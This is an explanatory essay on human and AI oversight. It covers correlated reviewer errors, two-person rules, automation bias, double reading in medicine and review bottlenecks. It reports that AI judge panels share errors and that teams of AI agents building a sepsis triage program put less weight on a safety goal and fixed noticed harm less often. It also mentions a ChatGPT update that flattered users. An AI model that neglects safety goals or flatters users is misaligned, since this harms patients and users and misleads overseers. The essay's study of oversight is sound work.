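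Screening for foreign ties would probably have flagged the former OpenAI engineer accused of spying, who prosecutors say was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, but whether it would have been right to flag him is still in dispute. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that the judge who granted him bail on November 24 cited insufficient evidence that he had spied for the Saudi government. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that prosecutors have since asked for his return to custody, arguing that his Saudi connections give him a reason to flee.

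### Privacy, hiring and dissent

People in the nuclear program give up a great deal of privacy, which can work against the program's purpose, because someone who expects to be suspended for seeing a psychiatrist may not see one. The manual protects privacy in some cases. For example, a victim of sexual assault can keep the report confidential, and medical staff can then recommend a suspension without telling the certifying official about the assault. An AI company that wanted similar candour would need medical or counselling staff whom employees trusted to keep secrets from their managers.

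The obvious danger in hiring is that a company treats nationality or religion as a warning sign. Bunn and Sagan's most uncomfortable case is Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, who in 1984 refused to move her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter after she had ordered an attack on Sikh separatists. Two of them killed her. Bunn and Sagan conclude that leaders should not overrule security staff for purely political reasons. That may be right about bodyguards in a crisis, but excluding people by religion or nationality would be a bad hiring rule for AI companies, which recruit from all over the world. It would turn away many loyal people for each traitor and give a new grievance to those it insulted but did not exclude.

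The harm screening does to dissent is harder to see and, for overseers, probably more serious. It may be reasonable to ask someone guarding a warhead for a "positive attitude" towards the work, but an AI company that asked for one would tend to lose the employees who think a model is unsafe or a launch too hasty. Some of those employees might be easier for an outside recruiter to win over, as RAND's example of a person who thinks AI is moving too fast suggests. But they are also the most likely to object when everyone else is content, and without them more of a team's mistakes would be shared by all its members.

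A company can reduce this risk by acting on employees' conduct, such as entering a room without permission, rather than their opinions. It can also let someone outside an employee's chain of command decide on removals. But both safeguards make removal slower, and nobody removed Hasan partly because the procedure was slow and tiresome.

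## How much a second overseer helps when errors are correlated

If screening has worked and every overseer is honest, sober and competent, the benefit of adding a second one depends on how often both miss the same defect. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 code changes are defective, as before, but a better reviewer misses only 10 of them. If a second reviewer is just as good and the two miss defects independently, the second catches 90% of the defects the first missed, so only one of the 100 gets past both.

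Much of the appeal of a second overseer comes from multiplying the two people's error rates to estimate how often both will miss a problem. This estimate is usually too optimistic, even if the two have never met.

### Why strangers miss the same defects

The explanation comes from research on N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority's answer. Engineers hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why they generally would not, and their argument applies equally well to people checking a colleague's work.

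Some defects are harder to spot than others. Let θ(x) be the proportion of overseers, in some large pool, who would miss defect x. Now draw two overseers at random from the pool and keep them apart. On any one defect their misses are independent, so the chance that both miss it is θ(x)². The chance for a defect picked at random is the average of θ(x)² over all the defects. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

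P(both miss) = p² + Var(θ)

where p is the average miss rate and Var(θ) measures how much difficulty varies from one defect to another. Independence would give p² alone. A variance is never negative, so on average the pair does worse than that unless every defect is equally hard.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another a 60% chance. If each condition is equally likely, a single coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. Neither coin affects the other. They simply face the same condition on each toss, as two reviewers face the same defect. (The result is an average over many possible pairs. A particular pair may be lucky and have blind spots that don't overlap.)

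The effect can be much larger than one percentage point. Suppose that 90 of the 100 defects are ordinary ones that 2% of reviewers miss, and the other 10 are timing errors that 82% of reviewers miss. One reviewer misses 1.8 ordinary defects and 8.2 timing errors on average, which makes 10. Two reviewers, either of whom can reject a change, both miss

90 × 0.02² + 10 × 0.82² ≈ 6.8

defects. The formula gives the same answer, since p² is 0.01 and the variance is 0.0576, which add up to 0.0676.

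The second reviewer catches 90% of all defects but only about a third of those the first reviewer misses. They therefore remove about three more defects, rather than the nine expected if the two reviewers' errors were independent. Most of the defects the first reviewer misses are timing errors, which the second is also bad at catching.

### Vetoes, votes and false alarms

If either reviewer can veto a change, the company also rejects more good changes. Suppose each reviewer wrongly rejects 45 (5%) of the 900 good changes, independently of the others. The company could instead use a majority vote of three reviewers. If each reviewer independently misses a given defect with probability p, the chance that at least two miss it is 3p² − 2p³. Applying this formula to each kind of defect separately gives the totals below.

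| Rule | Defects missed if misses were independent | Defects missed when ten are hard | Good changes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10 | 10 | 45 |
| Two, either can reject | 1 | 6.8 | 88 |
| Three, any can reject | 0.1 | 5.5 | 128 |
| Majority of three | 2.8 | 9.3 | 6.5 |
| Majority of five | 0.9 | 9.6 | 1 |
| Very large majority | 0 | 10 | 0 |

A second reviewer with a veto rejects 43 more good changes. If the two reviewers' errors were independent, that would be fewer than five for each extra defect caught, but with ten hard defects it is about 13. That may still be worthwhile if the defect could leak customers' data and a rejected change only needs another look, but it would not be for typing errors in a help page.

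Majority voting hardly helps with the defects in this example, and its results get worse as the group grows beyond three. A majority vote is more likely than a single reviewer to catch the ordinary defects, which most reviewers catch, but less likely to catch the timing errors, which most reviewers miss. Eckhardt and Lee showed that a very large group will miss every item that more than half of the pool would miss. If no item is that hard, majority voting does at least as well on average as a single overseer.

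False alarms are probably correlated too, because some harmless changes look alarming to everyone. Suppose that 37% of reviewers would reject each of 100 odd-looking good changes, and 1% would reject each of the other 800. One reviewer still rejects 45. Two reviewers with vetoes reject about 76, compared with 88 if their errors were independent, so correlation reduces the number of good changes lost to vetoes. But a majority of three rejects about 31, compared with 6.5 if errors were independent, which removes most of the advantage of voting over a single reviewer.

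Eckhardt and Lee worked through an example with far more reliable components, programs that fail on about two inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, five versions would bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion, but with the variation in difficulty they assumed, it would take 17. They had almost no data on how difficulty varies, so these figures only illustrate the size of the problem.

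### Condorcet's jury theorem

Much of the confidence in large panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who proved in 1785 that if each member of a jury is more likely to be right than wrong, and they vote independently, the majority verdict becomes more reliable as the jury grows and approaches certainty. The "independent" column of the table shows this pattern: panels of one, three and five reviewers, deciding by majority, miss 10, 2.8 and 0.9 defects.

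The theorem is correct, but its conditions are strict. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021), a survey of later work, describes theorems with rival conclusions, such as that some small group is best, or that even an enormous group can be wrong. Both happen in the code example, where three is the best size for a majority vote and an unlimited number of reviewers would still miss ten defects.

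Dietrich and List explain in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors' votes would be independent only if nothing linked them except the truth about whether the defendant is guilty. In a real trial, the truth reaches the jurors through evidence that they all hear. If a witness lies convincingly, enlarging the jury from 12 to 1,200 doesn't help, because all the jurors hear the same lie. Two approvers who rely on the same test report are in a similar position.

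### The effective number of overseers

Statisticians often express the loss from correlation as an effective number, the number of independent overseers who would be worth as much as the real panel. If n overseers have equally variable errors, and every pair of them has correlation r, then

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The variance of an average of n independent errors is 1/n of the variance of one error. If the errors have correlation r, it is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of that variance. The effective number of overseers is the size of the independent panel that would do equally well, which is n/(1 + (n − 1)r). This approaches 1/r as n grows, so with a correlation of 0.2, no panel of any size does better than five independent people.

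For two overseers from the same pool, r is Var(θ) / (p(1 − p)). In the code example that is 0.0576 / 0.09, or 0.64. Two reviewers are therefore worth about 1.2 independent ones, ten are worth about 1.5, and no number of reviewers is worth more than about 1.6.

The effective number is a useful warning but a poor forecast of a panel's accuracy, because it always rises as the panel grows, even where a majority vote is getting worse. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula is exact for the raw average error only if the judges' errors are equally variable. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation could capture something that varies from item to item.

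Recent measurements come mostly from panels of AI models that judge other models' outputs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have reached about 94%.

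Even when the nine judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimous and wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a milder case, in which ten judges with an average correlation of 0.21 provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Using different model families, prompt styles or training runs did not eliminate the shared errors.

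Human annotators did better in Kohli's comparison, with an effective number of 5.8 on the same dataset and between 4.0 and 4.8 on two others. But the answer key was the majority view of 100 annotators, so a mistake that most of them made would count as a right answer. The figures can therefore show that people share fewer idiosyncrasies than models do, but not how often most people make the same mistake.

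### Dependence in nuclear power plants

Safety engineers at nuclear plants need a number for the chance that a second person will also fail. The best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP, which Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, set out for the American nuclear regulator. An analyst first estimates k, the chance that a person would fail at a task if nothing had gone wrong before it. The analyst then chooses one of five levels of dependence on the preceding action, by considering things like how close together the two actions are in time and place. With a k of 10%, the levels give these results:

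| Level of dependence | Chance of failing after an earlier failure | If k is 10% | Defects both miss, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 10% | 1 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 14.5% | 1.5 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 22.9% | 2.3 |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 55% | 5.5 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10 |

Each equation is a weighted average of k and 1, where 1 means certain failure. The weights on certain failure are 0, 5%, 14.3%, 50% and 100%. When both people have the same miss rate, this weight equals the correlation r. The reviewers in the code example, with r = 0.64, fall between high and complete dependence.

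For very reliable people, the choice of dependence level matters more than the estimate of k. If k is one in 1,000, even low dependence raises the chance of a second failure to about 5%, or roughly fifty times k. It is therefore more useful to choose the level carefully than to refine k.

*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that the handbook assigned the weights without a documented technical basis and recommended revising them when data became available. Analysts have nonetheless used them unchanged for more than forty years.

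Yang and Park tried to estimate the weights from an experiment in which students ran a simulated reactor through a startup. For each pair of consecutive actions, they counted how often a student who failed the first also failed the second. The rate ranged from 20% to 100% in their eight published examples, which suggests the handbook's low and moderate levels may be too optimistic.

The estimates are very rough, though. Each pair had between 12 and 16 trials, and none had more than two in which the student failed both actions. One of the 100% estimates depends on a single student. Yang and Park also set k to 0.001, a standard value from another method, because they thought earlier mistakes had already affected the students' failure rates. That choice pushes the estimates up. In one pair, 53% of the students who failed the first action also failed the second, which gave a weight of 53%. But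 a third of all the students failed the second action, and with a k of one third, the weight falls to 30%. Yang and Park describe the analysis as preliminary and are collecting more data.

Under newer guidance from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, the analyst first identifies what relationship between two failures could make them dependent. If the failures are neither independent nor completely dependent, the analyst then makes a rough screening estimate or analyzes them further. This at least requires the analyst to name a cause before choosing a number.

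### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

The classic experiment on whether people's errors are independent looked at errors in computer programs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine to write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students worked separately and could not discuss the project with one another. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all of them on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

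Six of the programs never failed, and the average one failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If program i fails on a fraction pᵢ of inputs and failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on a given input is the product of all the (1 − pᵢ). Subtracting that, and the chance that exactly one fails, from 1 gives the chance that two or more fail. With Knight and Leveson's published failure counts, this predicts about 127 joint failures over a million inputs, about a tenth of the actual number. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* calculates the same expected figure.

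About half the faults occurred in more than one program. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but goes wrong with the rounding that the specification required. Every common fault in the researchers' first analysis involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher was not the explanation. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, which is consistent with Eckhardt and Lee's model.

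Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and several of his former students objected strongly. They argued that the programs were small, that Knight and Leveson had imposed no proper development method, that 200 tests were too few, and that UCLA's own experiments had produced different results. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The UCLA study that supposedly disagreed had counted similar faults in the programs' text and had not tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics had since repeated the analysis on 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's, and had also rejected the hypothesis that the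 programs failed independently.

The reply is convincing on the main point, which was narrow. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for their problem. Their results left open whether stricter methods could reduce the overlap, and they agreed that all the university experiments, including their own, had limits.

Redundancy still reduced failures. A majority vote of three programs, averaged over all possible trios, failed on about 37 inputs in a million. That is roughly 19 times better than one program, but some 30 times worse than the one or so failures per million expected if the programs had failed independently.

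Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the first 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle sometimes covers them.

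Majority voting among three of these programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But more than half of all the single-program failures came from one very bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and which two better programs could always outvote. Voting could not correct mistakes that most of a trio shared. Such mistakes made the worst trio fail on 419 inputs, and about one trio in 20 or more did equally badly.

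### When nobody can measure the overlap

These experiments worked because the programs failed often enough to count. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, describe what happens when failures are rare. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours on average, and fail together once in ten million hours. If their failures were independent, joint failures would be a thousand times rarer. An engineer could run the versions for 100 years without seeing a joint failure, conclude that they fail independently, and greatly overestimate the system's safety.

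Ordinary review is at the easy end of this scale. With the miss rates in the code example, two reviewers who each checked the same 500 planted defects would both miss about 34 of them, compared with five if their errors were independent, and a manager would easily see the difference. Approvals that could lead to disaster are at the hard end. No company will make enough of them to learn how often two senior people would both get one wrong, so any figure for their joint error rate depends on an assumption about correlation that the company cannot check.

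### Choosing someone with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's result assumes that both overseers come from the same pool. If they come from different pools, with average miss rates p₁ and p₂ and difficulties θ₁ and θ₂, the formula becomes

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

The covariance is positive when both pools struggle with the same defects and negative when each is good at catching the defects the other finds hard. Two overseers from different pools can therefore be less likely to miss the same defect than if their errors were independent. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, a follow-up to Eckhardt and Lee's work, found that using different development methods lowers the chance that several versions fail at once.

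Suppose a piece of work contains 100 defects, and the first reviewer misses 82% of the ten timing errors and 2% of the rest, or about ten defects in total. If the second reviewer is equally accurate but has a different blind spot of ten defects, the pair misses about 0.4 defects on average, fewer than the one expected if their errors were independent. A much weaker reviewer can also be a better second choice than a strong one who shares the first reviewer's blind spot. With a second reviewer who misses 30% of every kind of defect, including timing errors, the pair misses three. With one who misses only 10% overall but is also weak on timing errors, it misses about 6.8.

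It is easy to choose a second overseer who differs from the first in ways that do little to prevent shared errors. Ron and colleagues varied the coding tool, the model and the language. They could compare failures in 158 pairs of programs from different tools, and both programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 87 (55%) of them, compared with 65% of pairs from the same tool. A company looking for a second reviewer would learn more from the defects each candidate has missed before than from where the candidate trained or works.

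## Why two-person rules work worse for judging AI outputs

A second overseer with different weaknesses helps, but two-person rules still work less well for reviewing an AI system's outputs than for guarding a weapon. A technician who sees a partner reach for the wrong panel knows at once that something is wrong. Someone who reads an AI system's answer to a legal question may not know whether it is right, and a second reader may not know either.

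### Approving an action and judging an output

A second person can see when a technician departs from the written steps. But a fault in an AI output is often an omission, such as a missing warning or a case the code doesn't handle, and nothing on the screen draws attention to it.

Some AI outputs can't be judged simply as right or wrong. Raters can check whether a program calculates the right total, but two of them can disagree about which reply to a grieving user is better without either being mistaken. When they do, the second opinion reflects a difference in taste and doesn't catch an error.

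Under a two-person rule, a technician's partner sees the work directly, but a second reviewer of an AI output normally reads the same text as the first. That text often comes with the first reviewer's approval and the AI's own confident explanation. If the explanation is misleading, it can mislead both reviewers.

Watching a technician takes as long as the work does. But an AI system can write a long code change in minutes, and a reviewer might need hours to understand it properly, so the reviewer will be strongly tempted to skim.

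Under a two-person rule for weapons, refusing to continue usually leaves the weapon locked up, which is safe. But rejecting a good AI-written security fix leaves the security hole open, and a rater who must pick the better of two answers cannot reject both. Refusing also delays a colleague and may start an argument.

Some decisions about AI do meet the nuclear conditions, including copying model weights and changing a live prompt. Releasing a model meets them only partly. Signing the release is a discrete action, and a company can easily require two signatures, but the signatories are vouching for a judgment about how the model behaves, and both may be relying on one person's assessment.

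### The Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. The lead pilot flew past the helicopters, mistook them for Hinds, a Soviet-built type that Iraq used, and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman made his own pass and radioed "Tally two", which means only that he could see two aircraft, but the lead pilot heard it as agreement. The wingman had not identified the helicopters himself and was relying on the lead pilot.

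A two-person rule suits firing a missile quite well, and the wingman could have objected. But the decision to fire depended on a judgment that only one of the two pilots had made, and each thought the other had settled it.

### Pairs with a flawed computer

When two people judge an AI's output, they may defer to the AI as well as to each other. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it.

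A partner does not necessarily protect against this. In an experiment Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA, 48 students working alone and 48 pairs used a simple flight simulator. A computer aid told them when to press buttons in response to gauges and a map. They knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and map never did. Over four flights, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the unannounced events and obeyed 3.25 of the wrong instructions. Having a partner made no significant difference to either number.

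Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the experiment as *Automation bias and errors* (2000). The pairs were students, not trained crews, and the co-pilots had to solve multiplication problems while they monitored the flight. That may have left them little attention for the gauges, but a code reviewer with their own work to finish is in a similar position.

In a companion experiment, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. The aid still raised the number of correct responses overall, from about 84 to 89 out of 100. A company that adds an AI reviewer might likewise have fewer defects in total while its staff become much worse at noticing the ones the AI misses.

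Activity records may not reveal that a second checker is paying less attention. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), students looked for defects on circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had marked the ones it found. The robot made no mistakes for three rounds and then missed five defects. Students checking after the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five, compared with 4.2 for those working alone. Both groups took their time and inspected almost all of each board, so those helped by the robot were apparently paying less attention to what they looked at.

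### Second readers in hospitals

Medicine provides some of the best evidence on second readers, because doctors often learn later who had the disease. In part of the Netherlands, two radiologists separately read each of 99,013 screening mammograms, and the service recalled a woman for tests if either radiologist asked for it. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) report in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* that the first readers found 616 cancers and the second readers found another 82. The second readers also added 530 false alarms, more than six for each extra cancer, while the first readers raised fewer than four for each cancer they found.

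These figures allow a rough check on whether the readers' misses were independent. Both readers missed another 168 cancers, of which a supervisor's review caught six and the other 162 came to light before the next screening. The first readers therefore found 71% of the 866 cancers and missed 250. If the second readers had also found 71% of those 250, they would have caught about 178, but they caught 82, or about a third. Some of the 162 cancers probably weren't visible yet at the screening, so the true proportion is probably higher than a third. The second reader clearly helped, though perhaps much less than multiplying error rates would suggest.

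Seeing the first reader's decision can change the second reader's. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed the records of 1.1 million women at 43 English screening centres, where a further opinion settled disagreements. For women at their first screening, when the first reader asked for a recall, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, hiding the decision made no difference. Cases where the two readers agree usually get no further opinion, so a second reader who defers to the first also removes a later check.

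Hiding the first reader's decision from the second was associated with slightly fewer recalls and about the same number of cancers found. But first readers also recalled fewer women when their decisions were hidden, and hiding a decision cannot influence the reader who already made it. At least part of the gap in recalls therefore probably came from differences between the centres.

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) directly measured the effort of volunteers who searched 320 blurred images for a rare letter E. People working alone found 40% of the targets. Pairs who could not see each other's marks found 71%, close to the 73% expected from their individual scores if they missed targets independently. The targets were unambiguous and the volunteers were under time pressure, so most misses were probably lapses, which a second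 look can correct.

In another version, second inspectors saw marks supposedly made by a colleague, which Cymek had scripted to be almost perfect. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for first inspectors, and raised far fewer false alarms. In the last quarter of the images, the scripted colleague marked nothing. In those images, the second inspectors found about a third of the targets, much as people working alone did, and combining their results with those of real first inspectors gave 67%. Each group had only about 20 people, so the study could easily have missed small effects.

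The evidence for double-checking medicines is weaker. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines given with two checkers and 2.98 with one. The researchers in that study questioned whether the difference was clinically important. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that two checkers do better than one. Most of the comparisons in that review did not define independent checking or record how often nurses did it.

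Staff often do much less than a double-check requires. In a simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff performed a median of one of the seven items in a double-check. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary among the reasons. It also warns that a check recorded as complete may have been anything from independent verification to a nurse confirming what a colleague had just suggested.

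### When everyone leaves it to someone else

Psychologists call the kind of shirking that Sagan feared among guards "diffusion of responsibility." In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, volunteers talking over an intercom heard another participant apparently having a seizure. Of those who believed nobody else could hear, 85% went for help during the seizure, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

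If those other listeners had been real and had acted independently, adding witnesses would have barely changed the chance that at least one person would help. It would have been 85% with one witness, 86% with two and 84% with five.

Teams of AI agents can behave similarly. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked AI models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a cost limit that made the goal unattainable, so the agents had to choose between them. A team of one manager and eight programmers generally put less weight on safety than a single agent running the same model. The team's program caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent's, by about 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview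 and 35 points with Opus 4.6, but only about one point with Sonnet 4.6.

Teams tested the finished program less often than single agents, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they did notice. Across the five models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap, whether each programmer had a dedicated reviewer, the programmers reviewed one another or the manager reviewed everything, and instructions to look specifically for safety problems did not help enough to change this. The most reliable fix was making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change any file, and having the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone.

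The same combination worked best on a second task, a news recommender, but there diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. All the models came from Anthropic, and another AI model judged from the transcripts whether agents had ignored a problem. Human teams may differ, but the result suggests that "someone should check this" is a poor instruction.

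### Two people for a face match

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, and it sets a two-person rule for systems that identify people remotely by their biometric features, such as face recognition on camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

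EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the likeliest uses, if they consider it disproportionate. The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems of this kind until 2 December 2027 at the latest.

A face match has a correct answer, so it suits a second checker better than many AI outputs do. But the system picks the closest faces from a database, so a wrong match will tend to look like the person in the footage. Two officers comparing the same photographs would both struggle with that resemblance, and the formula for joint misses predicts that they would often be wrong together. The second officer would add more by checking whether the suspect was in the city that day than by looking at the photographs again.

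The word "separately" should stop one officer from copying the other. However, the Act's preamble suggests that it could be enough for the system to log both verifications automatically. Such a log would show that two people had confirmed the result, but not whether one had copied the other.

### More changes than reviewers can read

A second check takes time that reviewers may not have. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. By April 2026 they were producing 3.1 times as many code changes as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of the changes as written by AI. The number of people reviewing changes had grown only 1.5 times.

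The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 1,000 changes the company used to produce, it now produces about 3,100, and the number with no human review has risen from about 110 to roughly 990. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved about twice as many changes without comment as before, as would happen if the time available for careful reading were fixed.

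He et al. found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, but this measure excludes defects that nobody has noticed yet. The company was also unusually well prepared for AI, so its experience may not be typical.

When reviewers are this busy, reading one change a second time means leaving another unread. Suppose a company has 1,000 code changes containing 100 defects, its reviewers have time for 1,000 careful readings, and each reading catches 80% of the defects in what it covers. Reading every change once catches 80 defects. Reading half of them twice catches only about 48, even if the two readers' misses are independent, because the other half go through unread.

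A first reading catches 80% of a change's defects, and a second adds only 16 percentage points. The second reader would therefore catch more defects by reading a change that nobody would otherwise read, unless the first change is at least five times as likely to be defective. If the second reader catches just a third of what the first missed, it must be at least twelve times as likely. Changes to payment systems or to the code that trains a model may deserve a second reading anyway, because a defect there would do more damage. Requiring two approvals for everything would probably lead to more approvals without comment.

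### Making the second check different

The easiest remedy is to hide the first reviewer's verdict until the second has recorded their own. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch comparison in which double reading found 83% of cancers when the second reader couldn't see the first reader's verdict and 76% when they could, though hiding the verdict also led to more unnecessary biopsies. In Cymek's experiments, pairs did about equally well either way. Talking first may be worse than seeing a verdict. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) includes a study of 100 chest X-rays in which single readers caught 33% of the lung cancers, two separate readers caught 46%, and two readers who examined the image together and agreed on a verdict caught only 37%. Separate reading also raised the false-alarm rate from 8% to 13%.

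Blinding the second reviewer to the first's judgment has to be enforced to be useful. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes that British reporting systems let second readers unblind themselves. Blinding also doesn't change the AI output, so a fluent but false answer can still persuade both reviewers independently.

Giving the second reviewer different skills or evidence looks more promising. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* studied eight Dutch radiologists, and the two breast specialists among them found 25 of the 37 cancers that only a second reader caught. Geijer and Geijer reviewed 46 studies in which disagreement rates ranged from 0.4% to 22% and were generally high when the second reader was a specialist. At a children's hospital, specialists had major disagreements with 22% of the reports on children referred there, and where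 doctors later established the diagnosis, the second reading was more accurate 90% of the time. But specialists who re-read emergency head scans found significant errors in only 0.4%, so a specialist is mainly worth paying for where the first reader lacks the expertise a case needs.

For AI outputs, the second reviewer could run a program that the first has only read, or look up the sources an answer cites. But people don't always use or share such evidence when they have it. The crew of a nearby radar plane had been in contact with the Black Hawks earlier, so they had information that neither fighter pilot could get by flying past again, but they did not pass it on in time. Skitka's students had reliable gauges in front of them and often followed the computer anyway. Reviewers therefore need an explicit duty to use the extra evidence, and enough time to do so.

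Whether it helps to appoint someone to find faults seems to depend on the details of the job. Skitka found that telling students they must verify the computer's instructions did not significantly reduce their errors, nor did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Students trained about the specific mistakes people make with automated aids obeyed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. They still missed just as many events that the computer did not announce. In Srinivasan and colleagues' study, the agent that improved teams could repair the program, while the reviewers could only approve work or ask for changes.

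A reviewer assigned to find faults also needs to know what counts as a fault. Before OpenAI released the update that made ChatGPT flatter users, a reviewer told just to be critical might have checked only for factual errors and missed the flattery.

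## Why human raters make the same mistakes

Raters make some of the same mistakes because some AI outputs are hard for almost everyone to judge. Much of that difficulty comes from how companies write guidelines, hire and pay raters, and train the models.

### Guidelines

If the guidelines are wrong, the raters who follow them most carefully make the mistake most reliably. For example, if guidelines for medical answers tell raters to prefer the more reassuring answer, raters who follow them will mark down a correct warning about a dangerous symptom. Adding more raters who follow the same guidelines will not correct the error.

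Raters may fill the gaps in vague guidelines in the same way, and adding raters then helps less than it would if each made different errors. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2023) suggests that someone labelling images under a vague standard may turn it into a simple rule of their own, such as treating every picture of a bleeding person as violent. Many raters would probably adopt that rule, and they would all mislabel a picture of a child's grazed knee.

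Their experiment gave 307 people clear rules, incomplete rules or a vague standard for labelling images, and offered some in each group a £3 bonus for accuracy on top of £4.50 in base pay. People with clear rules were 14% more accurate than people with the vague standard, while the bonus improved accuracy by only 3%. The group with both clear rules and the bonus got about 87% of labels right, but took 32% longer per image than the group with the vague standard and no bonus.

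Those rules were correct, but people who follow instructions this closely would presumably follow a wrong rule too, so detailed guidelines that generally make raters more accurate can also lead them to make the same mistakes wherever a rule is wrong. One safeguard that takes little effort is to let raters flag items where a rule gives an absurd result, and to have someone other than the rule's author read the flags.

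### Hiring people who already agree

Raters who disagree with the developer's own labels look careless, so companies have a reason to screen them out. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) gives an idea of ordinary practice in research. It recruited people through Prolific, a website for hiring study participants, and required them to live in the United States or Britain, speak English as their first language, have attended college and have an approval rating of at least 95%. It then tested their understanding with four quotations whose labels had drawn very high agreement in an earlier round. Each requirement is sensible, and together they keep out a lot of random clicking, but they also favour people who read a text the way the earlier raters did.

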